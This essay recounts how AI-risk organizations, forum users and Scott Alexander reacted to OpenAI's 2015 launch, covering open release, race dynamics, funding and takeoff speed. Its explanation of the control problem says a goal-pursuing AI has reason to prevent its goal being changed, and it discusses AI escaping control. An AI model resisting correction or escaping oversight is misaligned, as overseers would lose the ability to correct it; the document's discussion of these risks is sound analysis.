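# How AI-risk organizations and writers received OpenAI's launch in December 2015

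## What OpenAI announced in December 2015 and who was watching

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and, as of late 2026, one of a handful of leading AI developers. It started as a nonprofit research laboratory, which its founders announced on Friday 11 December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and a promise to share their work.

By December 2015, a small number of organizations and writers (the AI-risk community) had argued for years that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Several people behind OpenAI had voiced the same fear, yet their new laboratory would try to advance AI and give away much of what it found. The community immediately disagreed about whether this was good news.

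### The announcement

Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the founders' short statement in full and without comment the same day on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk organization. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the statement with "the OpenAI team", began by describing OpenAI as a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They argued that this freedom would let them concentrate on benefiting people.

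AI researchers had once expected to learn how to build general intelligence by writing a program that could play chess, but they learned much less than they had hoped. Then deep learning, a decades-old technique in which a network adjusts itself to fit data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, suddenly began to beat other methods at recognizing images and speech. Because progress had both disappointed and exceeded expectations, the founders thought nobody could predict when AI would match humans. They started OpenAI so that a leading institution would exist before then that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

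The founders did not say so, but to be a leading institution on that day, OpenAI would have to keep up with Google and everyone else until then. Most of its early effort would therefore go into capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more. The staff list fits that reading. Sutskever, the research director, was a deep-learning expert who had come from Google. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had held the same post at the payments company Stripe. The seven other founding members were engineers and machine-learning researchers. None of them came from the groups that studied AI risk full time. The co-chairs were Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, the president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups.

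The founders wrote that researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that any patents would be shared with the world. They did not promise to publish everything or say what the laboratory might hold back.

Altman had proposed a check of that kind in private, in an exchange that OpenAI (2024) published nine years later in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. On 20 November 2015 he wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk's reply dealt with other matters. He doubted the nonprofit structure and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it was probably better. The public statement three weeks later did not mention board consent, so outsiders could not assess the proposal.

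In the statement's only sentence on possible harm, the founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society, and just as hard to imagine how much it could harm society "if built or used incorrectly". The phrase covers two dangers, AI that its makers fail to control and AI that obeys someone with bad intentions. The founders did not say which worried them more, and did not describe a program of safety research.

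One other phrase about safety exists in two versions. In the text that Conn reprinted, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The same words appear in Durusau's *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), posted on a personal blog at 11:55 that night, and in news reports by AFP (*Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research*, 2015), the BBC (*Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI*) and MIT Technology Review (*A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*). On the page that OpenAI (2015) kept online in June 2026, still dated 11 December 2015, the sentence ends at "as possible", without "safely".

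The shorter wording, "as possible", may be nearly as old as the longer "as is possible safely". The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated the day of the launch, quotes it, though loosely, splicing together phrases from different paragraphs. The blogger Scott Alexander also quoted it on 17 December, in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). Either writer could have misquoted, but dropping only the last word of the longer version would leave "as is possible". An edit to OpenAI's page within the first week would explain both quotations, but they don't show which day any edit was made or why.

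The difference matters because readers went on to dispute whether safety should limit how widely AI spreads. If "safely" is left out, the only limit is feasibility. People who read the Future of Life Institute's copy and people who read Alexander's essay were therefore reacting to slightly different promises. OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, use a third wording, in which the laboratory wanted to help build "safe AI technology" and to spread AI's *benefits* as widely as possible, which is different from spreading AI itself.

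### The interview with Steven Levy

Musk and Altman explained themselves at more length the same day in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, published on Medium. Their answers were much less guarded than the statement.

Musk described the choice as one between many AIs and a small number, and told Levy, "We think probably many is good," in passages that Alexander reproduced. Writers on AI risk call a future with many comparably powerful AIs and no dominant system a multipolar outcome. Musk argued that power is hard to abuse when it is spread widely. The Kurzweil Library quoted the argument that if everyone has AI, no one person or small group can have "AI superpower". Altman contrasted OpenAI with Google, which had shareholders to enrich.

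Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman expected it would, and added that everyone would be able to use it, since "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". People who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share their versions. The promise to make everything available went much further than strongly encouraging researchers to publish, and many readers took it as the policy.

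Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil if he picked up what it released. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had "debated quite a bit". Altman answered that a great many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and together restrain the few who are not. He said the situation to fear was a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

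Altman compared two extremes, AI for everybody and one overwhelming AI. He did not address the middle case, in which a few careful laboratories keep their strongest work to themselves. Six days later, Alexander based much of an argument against open release on this exchange.

### The pledge and the money

The donors were Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon Web Services, the Indian company Infosys and Y Combinator's research arm. The founders wrote that the donors had committed $1 billion in total, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

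This figure was astonishing by the standards of the AI-risk community. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015), the two best-known research groups in the field each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The field's largest gift had been $10 million, from Musk.

The nonprofit received much less than $1 billion. In the March post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a reply to a lawsuit from Musk, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had received under $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, or about $135 million in total. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit and chose which emails to print, so its account should be read with some caution, but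 Fortune (2024) supports the figure for Musk, reporting from legal filings that he gave more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have known this in 2015, and those who wrote that December about a billion-dollar laboratory were taking the founders at their word. They overstated the sum by a factor of about seven but were right about the funding imbalance, since $135 million would have run either of the research groups in GiveWell's comparison for more than a century.

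### The people watching

The launch had a large general audience. On Hacker News, Y Combinator's discussion site for programmers, the announcement and the Levy interview were the day's top two posts, with 1,107 and 344 points (*HN Time Capsule*, 2015). Much of the press treated the danger as a curiosity. In *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, Lashinsky (2015) asked Fortune readers whether intelligent machines frightened them and answered "Me neither". MIT Technology Review's reporter had spent the week at the field's main technical conference, in Montreal, and came away thinking that even toddler-level intelligence would need much more than deep learning.

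The AI-risk community was far smaller and had been thinking about the question for longer. Its oldest organization was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did mathematical work on how to make advanced AI safe. The self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded it in 2000, and Thiel had been one of its major donors. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an Oxford University research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who studied threats to human survival, including AI. The newest organization was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and several colleagues had founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Musk was its main funder, which gave it a tie to OpenAI that the other two lacked.

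Most of the argument took place online. People interested in MIRI's work discussed it on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote about medicine, politics and AI on his personal blog, Slate Star Codex, for a readership well beyond LessWrong's. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, had its own forum and Facebook groups, and a growing share of its members ranked AI among their top priorities.

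Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave these people a common vocabulary. The title is Bostrom's word for an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Brundage (2015) noted in a review that the subject had previously been covered mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists. The book also reached OpenAI's future funders. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile published less than three weeks before the launch, credited Bostrom with "the status of a sage" among Silicon Valley's elite and mentioned that Musk had promoted the book on Twitter. Altman had written on a personal blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

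### Three ideas behind the reactions

Bostrom's readers judged OpenAI with the help of three ideas that most of the press did not use.

The control problem is the problem of making a very capable AI do what its makers intend. Ordinary programs already follow their instructions even when the programmer meant something else, and programmers deal with this by running the program, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Alexander's example is Google Maps, which still occasionally directed drivers over cliffs after years of refinement, and which Google then quietly patched. The worry is that patching will stop working when the program is smarter than the people trying to fix it. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, because it would then stop pursuing the original one. Understanding what its makers had in mind doesn't solve this, because a system can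 understand a wish without acting on it. MIRI's work was alignment research, the technical study of this problem.

A hard takeoff is a jump from weak to superhuman AI so fast that people have little time to test the system or react to it. In Alexander's illustration, AI is about as smart as a cow on 1 January and is rebuilding the solar system on 1 February. One common reason for expecting something like this is that AI research is itself an intellectual task, so a system good enough at it could improve its own design. The improved system could do so better still, and the steps might follow one another quickly. In a slow takeoff, the control problem looks more like ordinary engineering, because mistakes show up while people can still switch the machine off.

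Race dynamics arise when several developers want to finish first. Testing takes time, so a developer who stops to test may lose to one who does not. Each knows that the others are reasoning the same way, so all of them may cut their safety work even if every one of them would prefer that nobody did. The pressure grows with the value of coming first, and a hard takeoff would make coming first worth almost everything.

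In his reply about Dr. Evil, Altman took a position on the first two of these without naming them. Good people's AIs can restrain a bad person's AI only if the good people can control theirs and no single AI has gotten so far ahead that the others can't restrain it.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The founders and their future critics already knew each other. In early January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to bring together people who warned about advanced AI and people who were building it. Until then, the two groups had mostly known each other through essays and dismissive remarks in the press. Bostrom attended, as did Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman came from industry. They had founded DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought the year before. Academic computer scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley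 also attended.

The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Thousands of people signed it, many of them AI researchers with no previous connection to the AI-risk community. Within two weeks Musk promised FLI the $10 million that GiveWell later listed, to pass on to researchers as grants.

Musk and Sutskever, who was still working at Google, had both attended the conference. When OpenAI announced them as co-chair and research director in December, the staff of MIRI, FHI and FLI were judging people they had met and had some reason to think were sincerely concerned about the technology.

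## The first week: MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the forums

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, had talked with Altman and Brockman while they assembled OpenAI's team, and on launch day he welcomed the new laboratory on MIRI's blog.

### MIRI's post of 11 December

MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) is a roundup of the first eleven days of December. Soares began with a new Cambridge-led research center on the future of intelligence, which had a grant of $15 million over ten years. He then covered job openings, a mathematician who was joining MIRI the next day, and MIRI's winter fundraiser, which was close to its first target. He ended with OpenAI, which he called "the biggest news", and quoted its mission from the announcement, in the version that includes the word "safely".

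Soares gave his own opinion in three sentences. He wrote that Altman and Brockman had "expressed a keen interest in making sure that AI has a positive impact" and that MIRI was looking forward to working with their team. He was "optimistic that their entrance will result in promising new AI alignment research" alongside capabilities research.

He wrote nothing about open release, which most other readers noticed first, or about how a new competitor might affect a race. So he endorsed only the founders' intentions and some alignment research that did not yet exist, which is less than his tone suggests. The following Tuesday, Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, told Fan in *Inside OpenAI* (2015) that the laboratory was "not currently actively working on AI safety".

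Soares also had reasons to be polite, since he was asking the public for money that month and hoped to collaborate with the people he was describing. The head of a small nonprofit in that position does not usually publish his doubts, and Soares admitted in a note added in 2021 that he had some. The post is good evidence that MIRI had access to OpenAI's founders and wanted to keep it, but weaker evidence of what MIRI's staff expected to happen.

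A month later, MIRI's public writing no longer showed the earlier enthusiasm, though perhaps only because newsletters are terse. *Why MIRI Matters and Other MIRI News* (McCaleb and Bensinger, 2016) mentioned OpenAI in one neutral sentence among the links and linked to interviews with OpenAI's founders and Karpathy.

### Why a worried person might be pleased

Soares gave few reasons for his optimism. Other people in the community supplied better ones, and together they make a respectable case.

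According to Krakovna's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), OpenAI's people believed that breakthroughs would be safer in a nonprofit than in corporations with a financial interest in them. If a company needed a year to find out why its best system was behaving strangely, it would have to justify the delay to its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and it can wait if its donors have already promised more than it can spend. A leading developer that was able to stop was very valuable to anyone who feared race dynamics.

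The founders also knew the arguments about AI risk. Even Alexander, who attacked their plan, granted that the backers included people who had read Bostrom and were "pretty clued-in". Jimenez (2023), in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, considered Altman's posts from early 2015 some of the clearest statements of the danger by anyone at a company building such systems. Such concern was unusual among people with large AI budgets. Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu had compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At the Montreal conference where OpenAI made its debut, he changed the comparison to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, though he added that somebody should work on long-term safety. Somebody was going to employ the best deep-learning researchers anyway, so it was reasonable to prefer an employer who thought the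 problem was real.

Alignment work by MIRI's mathematicians in Berkeley can only help if the people who build AI systems use it. OpenAI had nine founding members, and Conn listed Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, among its advisers. If MIRI could get OpenAI's researchers to listen, it would reach a good part of the field's young talent at once, early enough to influence which designs they pursued.

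A weak point in the case is that nothing in it binds anyone. Sympathetic founders can change their minds or leave, and a nonprofit is free to wait but doesn't have to. A group of top researchers in one building will also advance capabilities quickly, whether or not anyone listens to MIRI.

### What the Future of Life Institute published

FLI published other people's views of OpenAI without saying who was right. It reprinted the founders' announcement on the first day, followed by Alexander's long essay against open release on 17 December and Fan's interview with Karpathy, a member of the laboratory who defended it, on 21 December.

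That was probably normal practice. When the Future of Life Institute (2016) ran an op-ed the next August urging AI companies to agree on what they would share, it added a note saying that it posted such pieces to prompt discussion and did not necessarily agree with them. FLI may also have been protecting Musk, who was both its main funder and OpenAI's co-chair, but then it probably would not have reprinted Alexander.

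On 27 December, Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, came closest to giving a verdict, near the end of a long report on the Montreal conference. She thought that the plan to open-source research "seems clearly good in the short and medium term" but raised "some concerns in the long run when getting closer to general AI". She then cited Karpathy's remark that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything and would decide case by case.

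Sharing research until it becomes dangerous is a sensible policy, and many people in the community would probably have agreed with it. But it depends on someone noticing when general AI is getting closer and stopping publication in time, and OpenAI's founders had said that general AI's arrival was hard to forecast.

Neither FHI nor the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University group that works on threats to humanity as a whole, seems to have published an opinion that December. Both were busy. CSER had helped secure the $15 million for the new Cambridge center, the only news in its entry in *The Effective Altruism Newsletter* (2015) of 14 December, and FHI was recruiting AI researchers. Bostrom responded later, in an academic paper.

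### The LessWrong thread

A user called Baughn posted a link to the announcement on LessWrong a few hours after it appeared. The post collected 34 points and 49 comments, according to GreaterWrong (2015), an alternative site for reading the forum. *HN Time Capsule* gives 376 comments for the equivalent post on Hacker News. LessWrong's users were more occupied with the future of the forum itself, and a post about it from two days earlier drew 313 comments. The OpenAI thread therefore records the views of a few dozen people at most, many of them writing in haste, but they found most of the important arguments within days.

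The first commenter noted that OpenAI would do deep-learning research and give away the results, and doubted that this would speed up "Friendly AI relative to AI as a whole". (Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals are good for people.) To see why relative speed matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that powerful AI is 30 years away and the work needed to make it safe will take 35, so safety arrives five years late. If open publication cuts both times by a fifth, to 24 and 28 years, safety is four years late. If it cuts only the time to powerful AI, safety is eleven years late. On this view, it isn't enough for OpenAI's research to be useful to everyone, including safety researchers, because it has to help them more than it helps everyone else.

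The same commenter later added that the founders didn't seem to know what they were doing. Another reader objected that this was just a rude way of disagreeing with them, and the commenter softened it to say that the strategy "might be counterproductive".

A more hopeful reader doubted that OpenAI would speed up AI much, arguing that deep learning already had plenty of money but too few skilled researchers, so a rich new employer would mostly draw them away from other employers. Someone else pointed out that Silicon Valley was "awash with cash" and that Apple alone had $200 billion in the bank, which made a billion dollars seem less significant.

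This is a good argument about the first year or two, but over a longer period high salaries draw more students into a field, and money buys computers as well as people. Within a year, MIRI's staff took the opposite view, writing that more money for cutting-edge research would bring general AI sooner. The hopeful reader also made an exception for acceleration from "connectedness and openness", which was what the first commenter was complaining about. The reader answered that some of the new connections might be with MIRI, so that safety researchers could influence the choice of designs and gain more than the rest of the field did. The two differed mostly in their guesses about how much OpenAI would listen to MIRI.

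The reader also made a point about growth. OpenAI's founders seemed keen to avoid an arms race, in which every advance makes rivals hurry more. A one-time boost to research might be worth accepting to prevent that, because compounding acceleration eventually overtakes any fixed head start. (The comment compares e^x with 2 + x.) This argument holds only if OpenAI would slow the race, and a new competitor could just as easily speed it up.

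Several people criticized Altman's answer about Dr. Evil, that many good AIs would restrain the occasional bad one. One objected that a person with a capable AI could ask it how to make chemical or biological weapons or break into computers, and that "not every attack necessarily has a defense". Where a defense exists, it may cost far more than the attack, because someone who wants to bomb a building can pick the least protected one, while the defender has to protect them all. Another commenter imagined Dr. Evil releasing a machine that turns the planet into grey goo, and the public responding with a machine that turns the goo a nicer color.

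The reply to Altman that I find hardest to answer appeared further down, in a digression about nuclear weapons.

People hold back from nuclear attack partly because everyone would notice the explosion and look for the attacker. An AI could pursue its owner's aims in ways that looked natural or pointed to someone else, and good people's AIs can't punish an attack that nobody has noticed.

This objection would apply to ordinary AI that did as its users asked. It doesn't depend on a hard takeoff or on AI escaping control, so it differs from the objection Alexander pressed that week.

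**Many AIs or one.** One of Altman's defenders on the forum wrote that if you don't expect a "foom" (the forum's slang for a hard takeoff), many slightly superhuman AIs are probably better than one, and that this was "a common and not unreasonable position". Someone replied that whoever owned the most processors could run the most copies and would therefore have the most power. OpenAI could give everyone the same software and still leave them very unequal, because some would have far more computers to run it on.

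In the longest comment in the thread on OpenAI, the writer compared two dangers. A single AI with almost the right goals might lock in its mistakes forever. Many AIs might fall into what the forum called multipolar traps, where competition drives everyone to a result that none of them wanted. The writer hoped that well-designed AIs could escape such traps by cooperating, and thought MIRI's mathematics was making progress on how they could do this. Two replies objected that cooperation between AIs doesn't help people if none of the AIs cares about people, and that if good goals are much harder to build than intelligence, a large group of AIs created at about the same time should contain no friendly ones.

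The case for many AIs therefore depends on a slow takeoff and on most of the AIs already being under control. In the long comment, the writer doubted that anyone could judge the two dangers fairly, because the choice between concentrated and scattered power so closely resembles the political quarrel between left and right.

Unlike Altman, one participant wanted a single organization to direct all work on friendly AI, or at least a single agency to set the rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. To this participant, MIRI and Bostrom seemed the natural choice to run it. Another replied that nuclear regulation was a poor model, given the thousands of hydrogen bombs on missiles, and that AI would be harder to regulate because governments at least agree that a nuclear explosion is serious.

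One commenter, who expected OpenAI to use a permissive software license, pointed out that such a license would not force it to keep publishing if it decided in twenty years that publishing was unwise. This was a better reading of the announcement than most people gave that week. It was somewhat reassuring for people who feared open release, but less so for those who had welcomed OpenAI because it would share its work.

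One reader argued that people can usually tell good mathematics or physics from bad, but a donor can fund the wrong safety research for years and never find out. The reader thought OpenAI's best start was to build AI, which gives results that anyone can measure and so would avoid the problem for a while. Later, however, if Musk or Altman held a false belief about safety, no experiment would reveal it, and they would eventually have to hand decisions to people with better judgment without being able to tell who those people were.

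One writer offered a charitable explanation for why OpenAI's announcement said little about safety. The writer argued that a billion-dollar project with such famous backers would look like a grab for power unless its founders emphasized openness, and that a mission more focused on safety would have made the coalition harder to assemble. This may be right, but founders with no plans for safety research would have published the same text, so the explanation gives no reason to trust OpenAI's founders.

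The hopeful reader who had raised the point about talent concluded that OpenAI "could actually be really good, it's just too early to tell". That was hard to dispute on 11 December, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what it would withhold or how many of its people would work on safety.

### The donors' question

Some readers had expected the money to go elsewhere. Altman had talked so much about AI risk that autumn that one of them had been "so sure that he was working out a deal to fund MIRI". Another found it ironic that MIRI was collecting small donations while a fortune went to a project that had not yet earned their confidence. MIRI (2015) had opened its fundraising drive at the start of the month, with news of a growing team and a move to a larger office. The drive raised $351,411 from 176 people, as McCaleb and Bensinger reported, and OpenAI's pledges were about 2,800 times that amount.

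Someone asked whether the launch had made it more urgent for small donors to give to MIRI now rather than later. The reply, in the LessWrong thread on OpenAI, was "I'm not sure", followed by two cases.

In the first case, OpenAI does the same work as MIRI. Most research has diminishing returns because people tackle the most promising problems first, so an extra dollar achieves less as others spend more on a problem. MIRI spent about $1.65 million in 2015. If OpenAI put $5 million a year into the same kind of research, total spending would roughly quadruple. If each doubling of that total buys the same amount of progress, an extra dollar to MIRI would then achieve about a quarter of what it did before.

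In the commenter's second case, OpenAI speeds up AI "without putting too much thought into friendly AI", so nobody has taken over MIRI's work and there is less time to finish it. The commenter concluded that it would then be "more important than ever" to give, and to give quickly. One reader had already acted on similar reasoning. This reader joked that OpenAI's plan was like protecting the world from bioweapons by giving them to everybody, then reported raising a quarterly donation to MIRI by 5% of income.

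The second case is less secure than it looks, because a shorter deadline makes a gift more valuable only if the research can still be ready in time, and MIRI's research was abstract and slow. If OpenAI brought powerful AI forward far enough, a donor might do better to support something quicker. The commenter also saw a reason to wait if human-level AI was more than thirty years off. In that case there would probably be another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse, and money saved until then would go further.

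A third answer came from Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had recently joined MIRI's staff. His appeal during the fundraiser, *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs* (Critch, 2015), did not mention OpenAI but dealt with the same problem. Critch argued that safety funding elsewhere made MIRI more valuable. He reasoned that academics who apply for grants have mostly decided already what they want to study and describe it to suit the funder, so somebody had to find the problems that everyone else was overlooking. He compared this to computer security, where experts look for ways to break a system before they trust it, and thought that machine-learning researchers were still "more in maker-mode than breaker-mode".

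If Critch was right, even a great deal of safety research at OpenAI would not have made gifts to MIRI redundant, and the first case fails. His argument is plausible for a young field, but it came from a MIRI employee during a fundraiser. It also relies on the claim that MIRI was unusually good at finding neglected problems, which an outside donor couldn't check.

### The Effective Altruism Forum

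Effective altruists left little trace of the donors' question on their own forum, although comparing charities is what they do. The mid-December posts in the index on GreaterWrong (2015) include pieces about legacy fundraising, list-style articles and a scheme for buying credit for other people's good deeds. The last was by Paul Christiano, who was working at OpenAI within a year. No post about the launch seems to survive from that month. Members may well have argued about it on Facebook, where old discussions are much harder to find.

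The fullest exchange came ten months later, when MIRI (2016) took questions on the forum on 12 October. Someone asked what its staff thought of OpenAI and whether they felt in competition with it. Rob Bensinger, who handled much of MIRI's public writing, classed OpenAI with DeepMind as mainly a capabilities organization, but one "unusually interested in long-term safety issues". Relations were good, and MIRI had helped to lead a discussion of safety at an OpenAI event and contributed to OpenAI Gym, a set of test environments for AI systems. This was the kind of collaboration Soares had hoped for, though on a small scale.

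Bensinger then listed what MIRI was doing differently because OpenAI existed. OpenAI was better placed than MIRI to persuade skeptics that the risk was serious, so MIRI could do less of that. As a nonprofit that favored cooperation, OpenAI might also mediate between the leading laboratories. But one more leading laboratory meant more chances for conflict and arms races, so MIRI was spending more of its outreach time encouraging the big developers to work together. More money for advanced research also meant less time before general AI arrived, so MIRI was shifting some attention to work that would be useful if it came soon.

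In the same session, Soares said he would consider MIRI less important if he saw evidence that universities and companies would do all the necessary kinds of alignment research without it. So he accepted the logic of the LessWrong commenter's first case but denied that it described the actual situation.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, reached a similar view by a different route. He had once thought that MIRI's abstract work could wait and that building a research field with ties to mainstream AI was more urgent. By late 2016 others were building that field. *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (Cotton-Barratt, 2016) gives as examples the safety teams that OpenAI and DeepMind were assembling, new grants, and a new center at Berkeley. He therefore donated to MIRI. He thought OpenAI's safety work had made a donation to MIRI more valuable because the two organizations were doing different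 work.

The forum's first broad comparison of AI-risk charities appeared on 13 December 2016, a year and two days after the launch, under the username Larks. Bensinger (2016), in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, identified the reviewer as Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst. Hoskin (2016), in *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, compared each organization's papers from that year with its budget. The section on OpenAI is three sentences long. Hoskin wrote that OpenAI "apparently has $1bn pledged" and seemed to be doing some good work, but he doubted that extra donations were best spent there. He promised a longer treatment the next year.

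*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out practical safety problems for machine-learning researchers, was his example of the good work. He called it arguably the best paper of the year, but elsewhere in the review he wrote that it was not really linked to any of the organizations he had covered. The confusion is understandable, since John Schulman was the only one of its six authors who had been on OpenAI's founding team, but Christiano and the lead author, Dario Amodei, had both joined by that autumn. If this was the alignment research Soares had hoped for, OpenAI had gained much of it by hiring researchers.

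Hoskin disclosed that he had once interned at MIRI and had friends at several of the charities. He wrote his own choice in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their minds first. His choice was to give to both MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI, and a smaller sum to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that had spent about $170,000 that year.

MIRI reported that 251 people gave $589,248 in its autumn 2016 fundraiser, during OpenAI's first year. It was the second-largest fundraiser MIRI had held. It fell $160,000 short of its target, but later donors made up the difference. These totals don't measure what people would have given if OpenAI had never existed.

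## Scott Alexander's case against open release

LessWrong commenters had objected to OpenAI's plan in paragraph-length comments. On 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published a complete argument against it, "Should AI Be Open?", on Slate Star Codex. Readers left 798 comments, and people continued to cite the essay. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), which looks back on a year of discussion about openness, lists the essay immediately after OpenAI's announcement.

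### The home-made bomb

Alexander opened with a parable based on H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which featured atomic bombs that a man could carry in a handbag. In the parable, a few rich and clever people take Wells seriously in 1920 and fear that the first country to build such a bomb will rule the world. They fund a research program and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is so rare that one country could control the supply. This worries them more, so they tell their physicists to find a design without it. The physicists succeed. Anyone who understands the new bomb can build it from the engine of a Model T Ford, but any mistake in building it will set it off and destroy the hemisphere. The sponsors are delighted that nobody can monopolize atomic weapons any more, so they send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

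The sponsors were right to fear a monopoly, and their plan does prevent one. But they missed the danger of accidents, which exists whatever the bomb's owner intends and grows with the number of people building bombs. If a million households try to build one, and each has a one in ten thousand chance of setting it off by accident, about a hundred bombs will go off, when even two would be enough for a catastrophe.

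The parable fits AI only if a builder lacks nothing but instructions, and if a mistake ruins everyone, not just the person who made it. Many commenters disputed the first condition.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought that Dr. Evil, the villain in Levy's question to the founders, was the wrong person to worry about. He complained that people kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave, when nobody knew how to make one obey. Alexander argued that if Dr. Evil ever did control the first superintelligence, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have solved the control problem.

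Alexander imagined a race between two other doctors. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could get out of control and kill everyone, and will test for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral wishes nobody harm but doesn't worry about that risk and wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good.

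A hypothetical timeline shows how publication undermines this hope. In 2040, Dr. Good's team works out how to build a superintelligence, which it needs three years to test. Dr. Amoral's weaker team would not work this out until 2045. If Dr. Good keeps the design secret, the safe system is ready in 2043, two years before Dr. Amoral could build one. If Dr. Good publishes the design in 2040, Dr. Amoral can run it that year, when testing has hardly started.

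In Alexander's model, Altman's assurance that most people are good doesn't help, because anyone with the design can switch it on, and only one person has to do so. The whole field's speed then depends on "the most careless person in the world", however careful the average developer is.

Alexander objected to OpenAI's openness rather than to the laboratory itself. In the comments he wrote that he would have been "pretty happy with OpenAI as long as it wasn't open". He imagined a team that secretly built up a lead over Dr. Amoral and used nothing it made until it was fairly sure that it was safe. He also approved of MIRI's plan to work out the theory of safety early, because if that work let Dr. Good test for one year instead of three, Dr. Good would need a much smaller lead.

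A commenter called vV_Vv thought such theory was premature when nobody knew what the machines would look like. Someone might prove that a machine behaves well if it finds the best possible way to pursue its goal, but real systems only approximate this, and an approximation could behave terribly. vV_Vv cited the work of Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, as an example, and Armstrong replied. He was finishing a paper with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind that applied a related idea, a way for people to interrupt a machine safely, to standard learning systems. This suggests that some early theory carries over to real systems, though it covers only one narrow property.

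### Why takeoff might be fast

Dr. Amoral's haste would kill everyone only if AI improves too fast for anyone to intervene and the owner of an untested AI cannot control it. Alexander gave reasons for both premises and referred readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the full case.

Alexander began his argument for a hard takeoff with evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only a few tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He imagined a scale of intelligence based on how much evolutionary work each animal required, with nematode worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Only a tenth of a point separates *Homo erectus*, which lions often ate, from modern humans, who have to pass laws to protect lions. An AI that climbed this scale steadily would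 seem unimpressive for most of the way and then quickly surpass humans.

A commenter called Gbdub replied that Alexander was confusing intelligence with technology. Gbdub argued that people a few hundred years ago were about as clever as people now, and that Isaac Newton could probably have contributed to the Manhattan Project once brought up to date. In Gbdub's view, most technological change since the spear came from people building on one another's discoveries. Alexander answered that intelligence speeds up discovery, and that computers also think faster. He said Newton, alone in a workshop, might need a million years to start the Industrial Revolution, but a fast enough machine could do a million years of thinking in days or weeks. Another commenter, NN, objected that Newton could never do it alone because he would have to build factories, and that inventors learn what works by trying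 things out.

NN makes a good point. A machine that thinks a million times faster than Newton still has to wait for its experiments. Evolution's record shows that a small difference in intelligence can eventually matter enormously, but it is much weaker evidence that this could happen in a month.

Alexander's second reason was that the limits on human intelligence look trivial. Selective breeding would make people smarter, he argued, so greater intelligence doesn't seem to require a brilliant new mechanism. One limit may be that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which is not a problem for computers. Researchers may need to discover only the basic principles, enough to build an AI as clever as a cow. They could then reach human intelligence by increasing the number of simulated neurons, and superintelligence by increasing it another tenfold.

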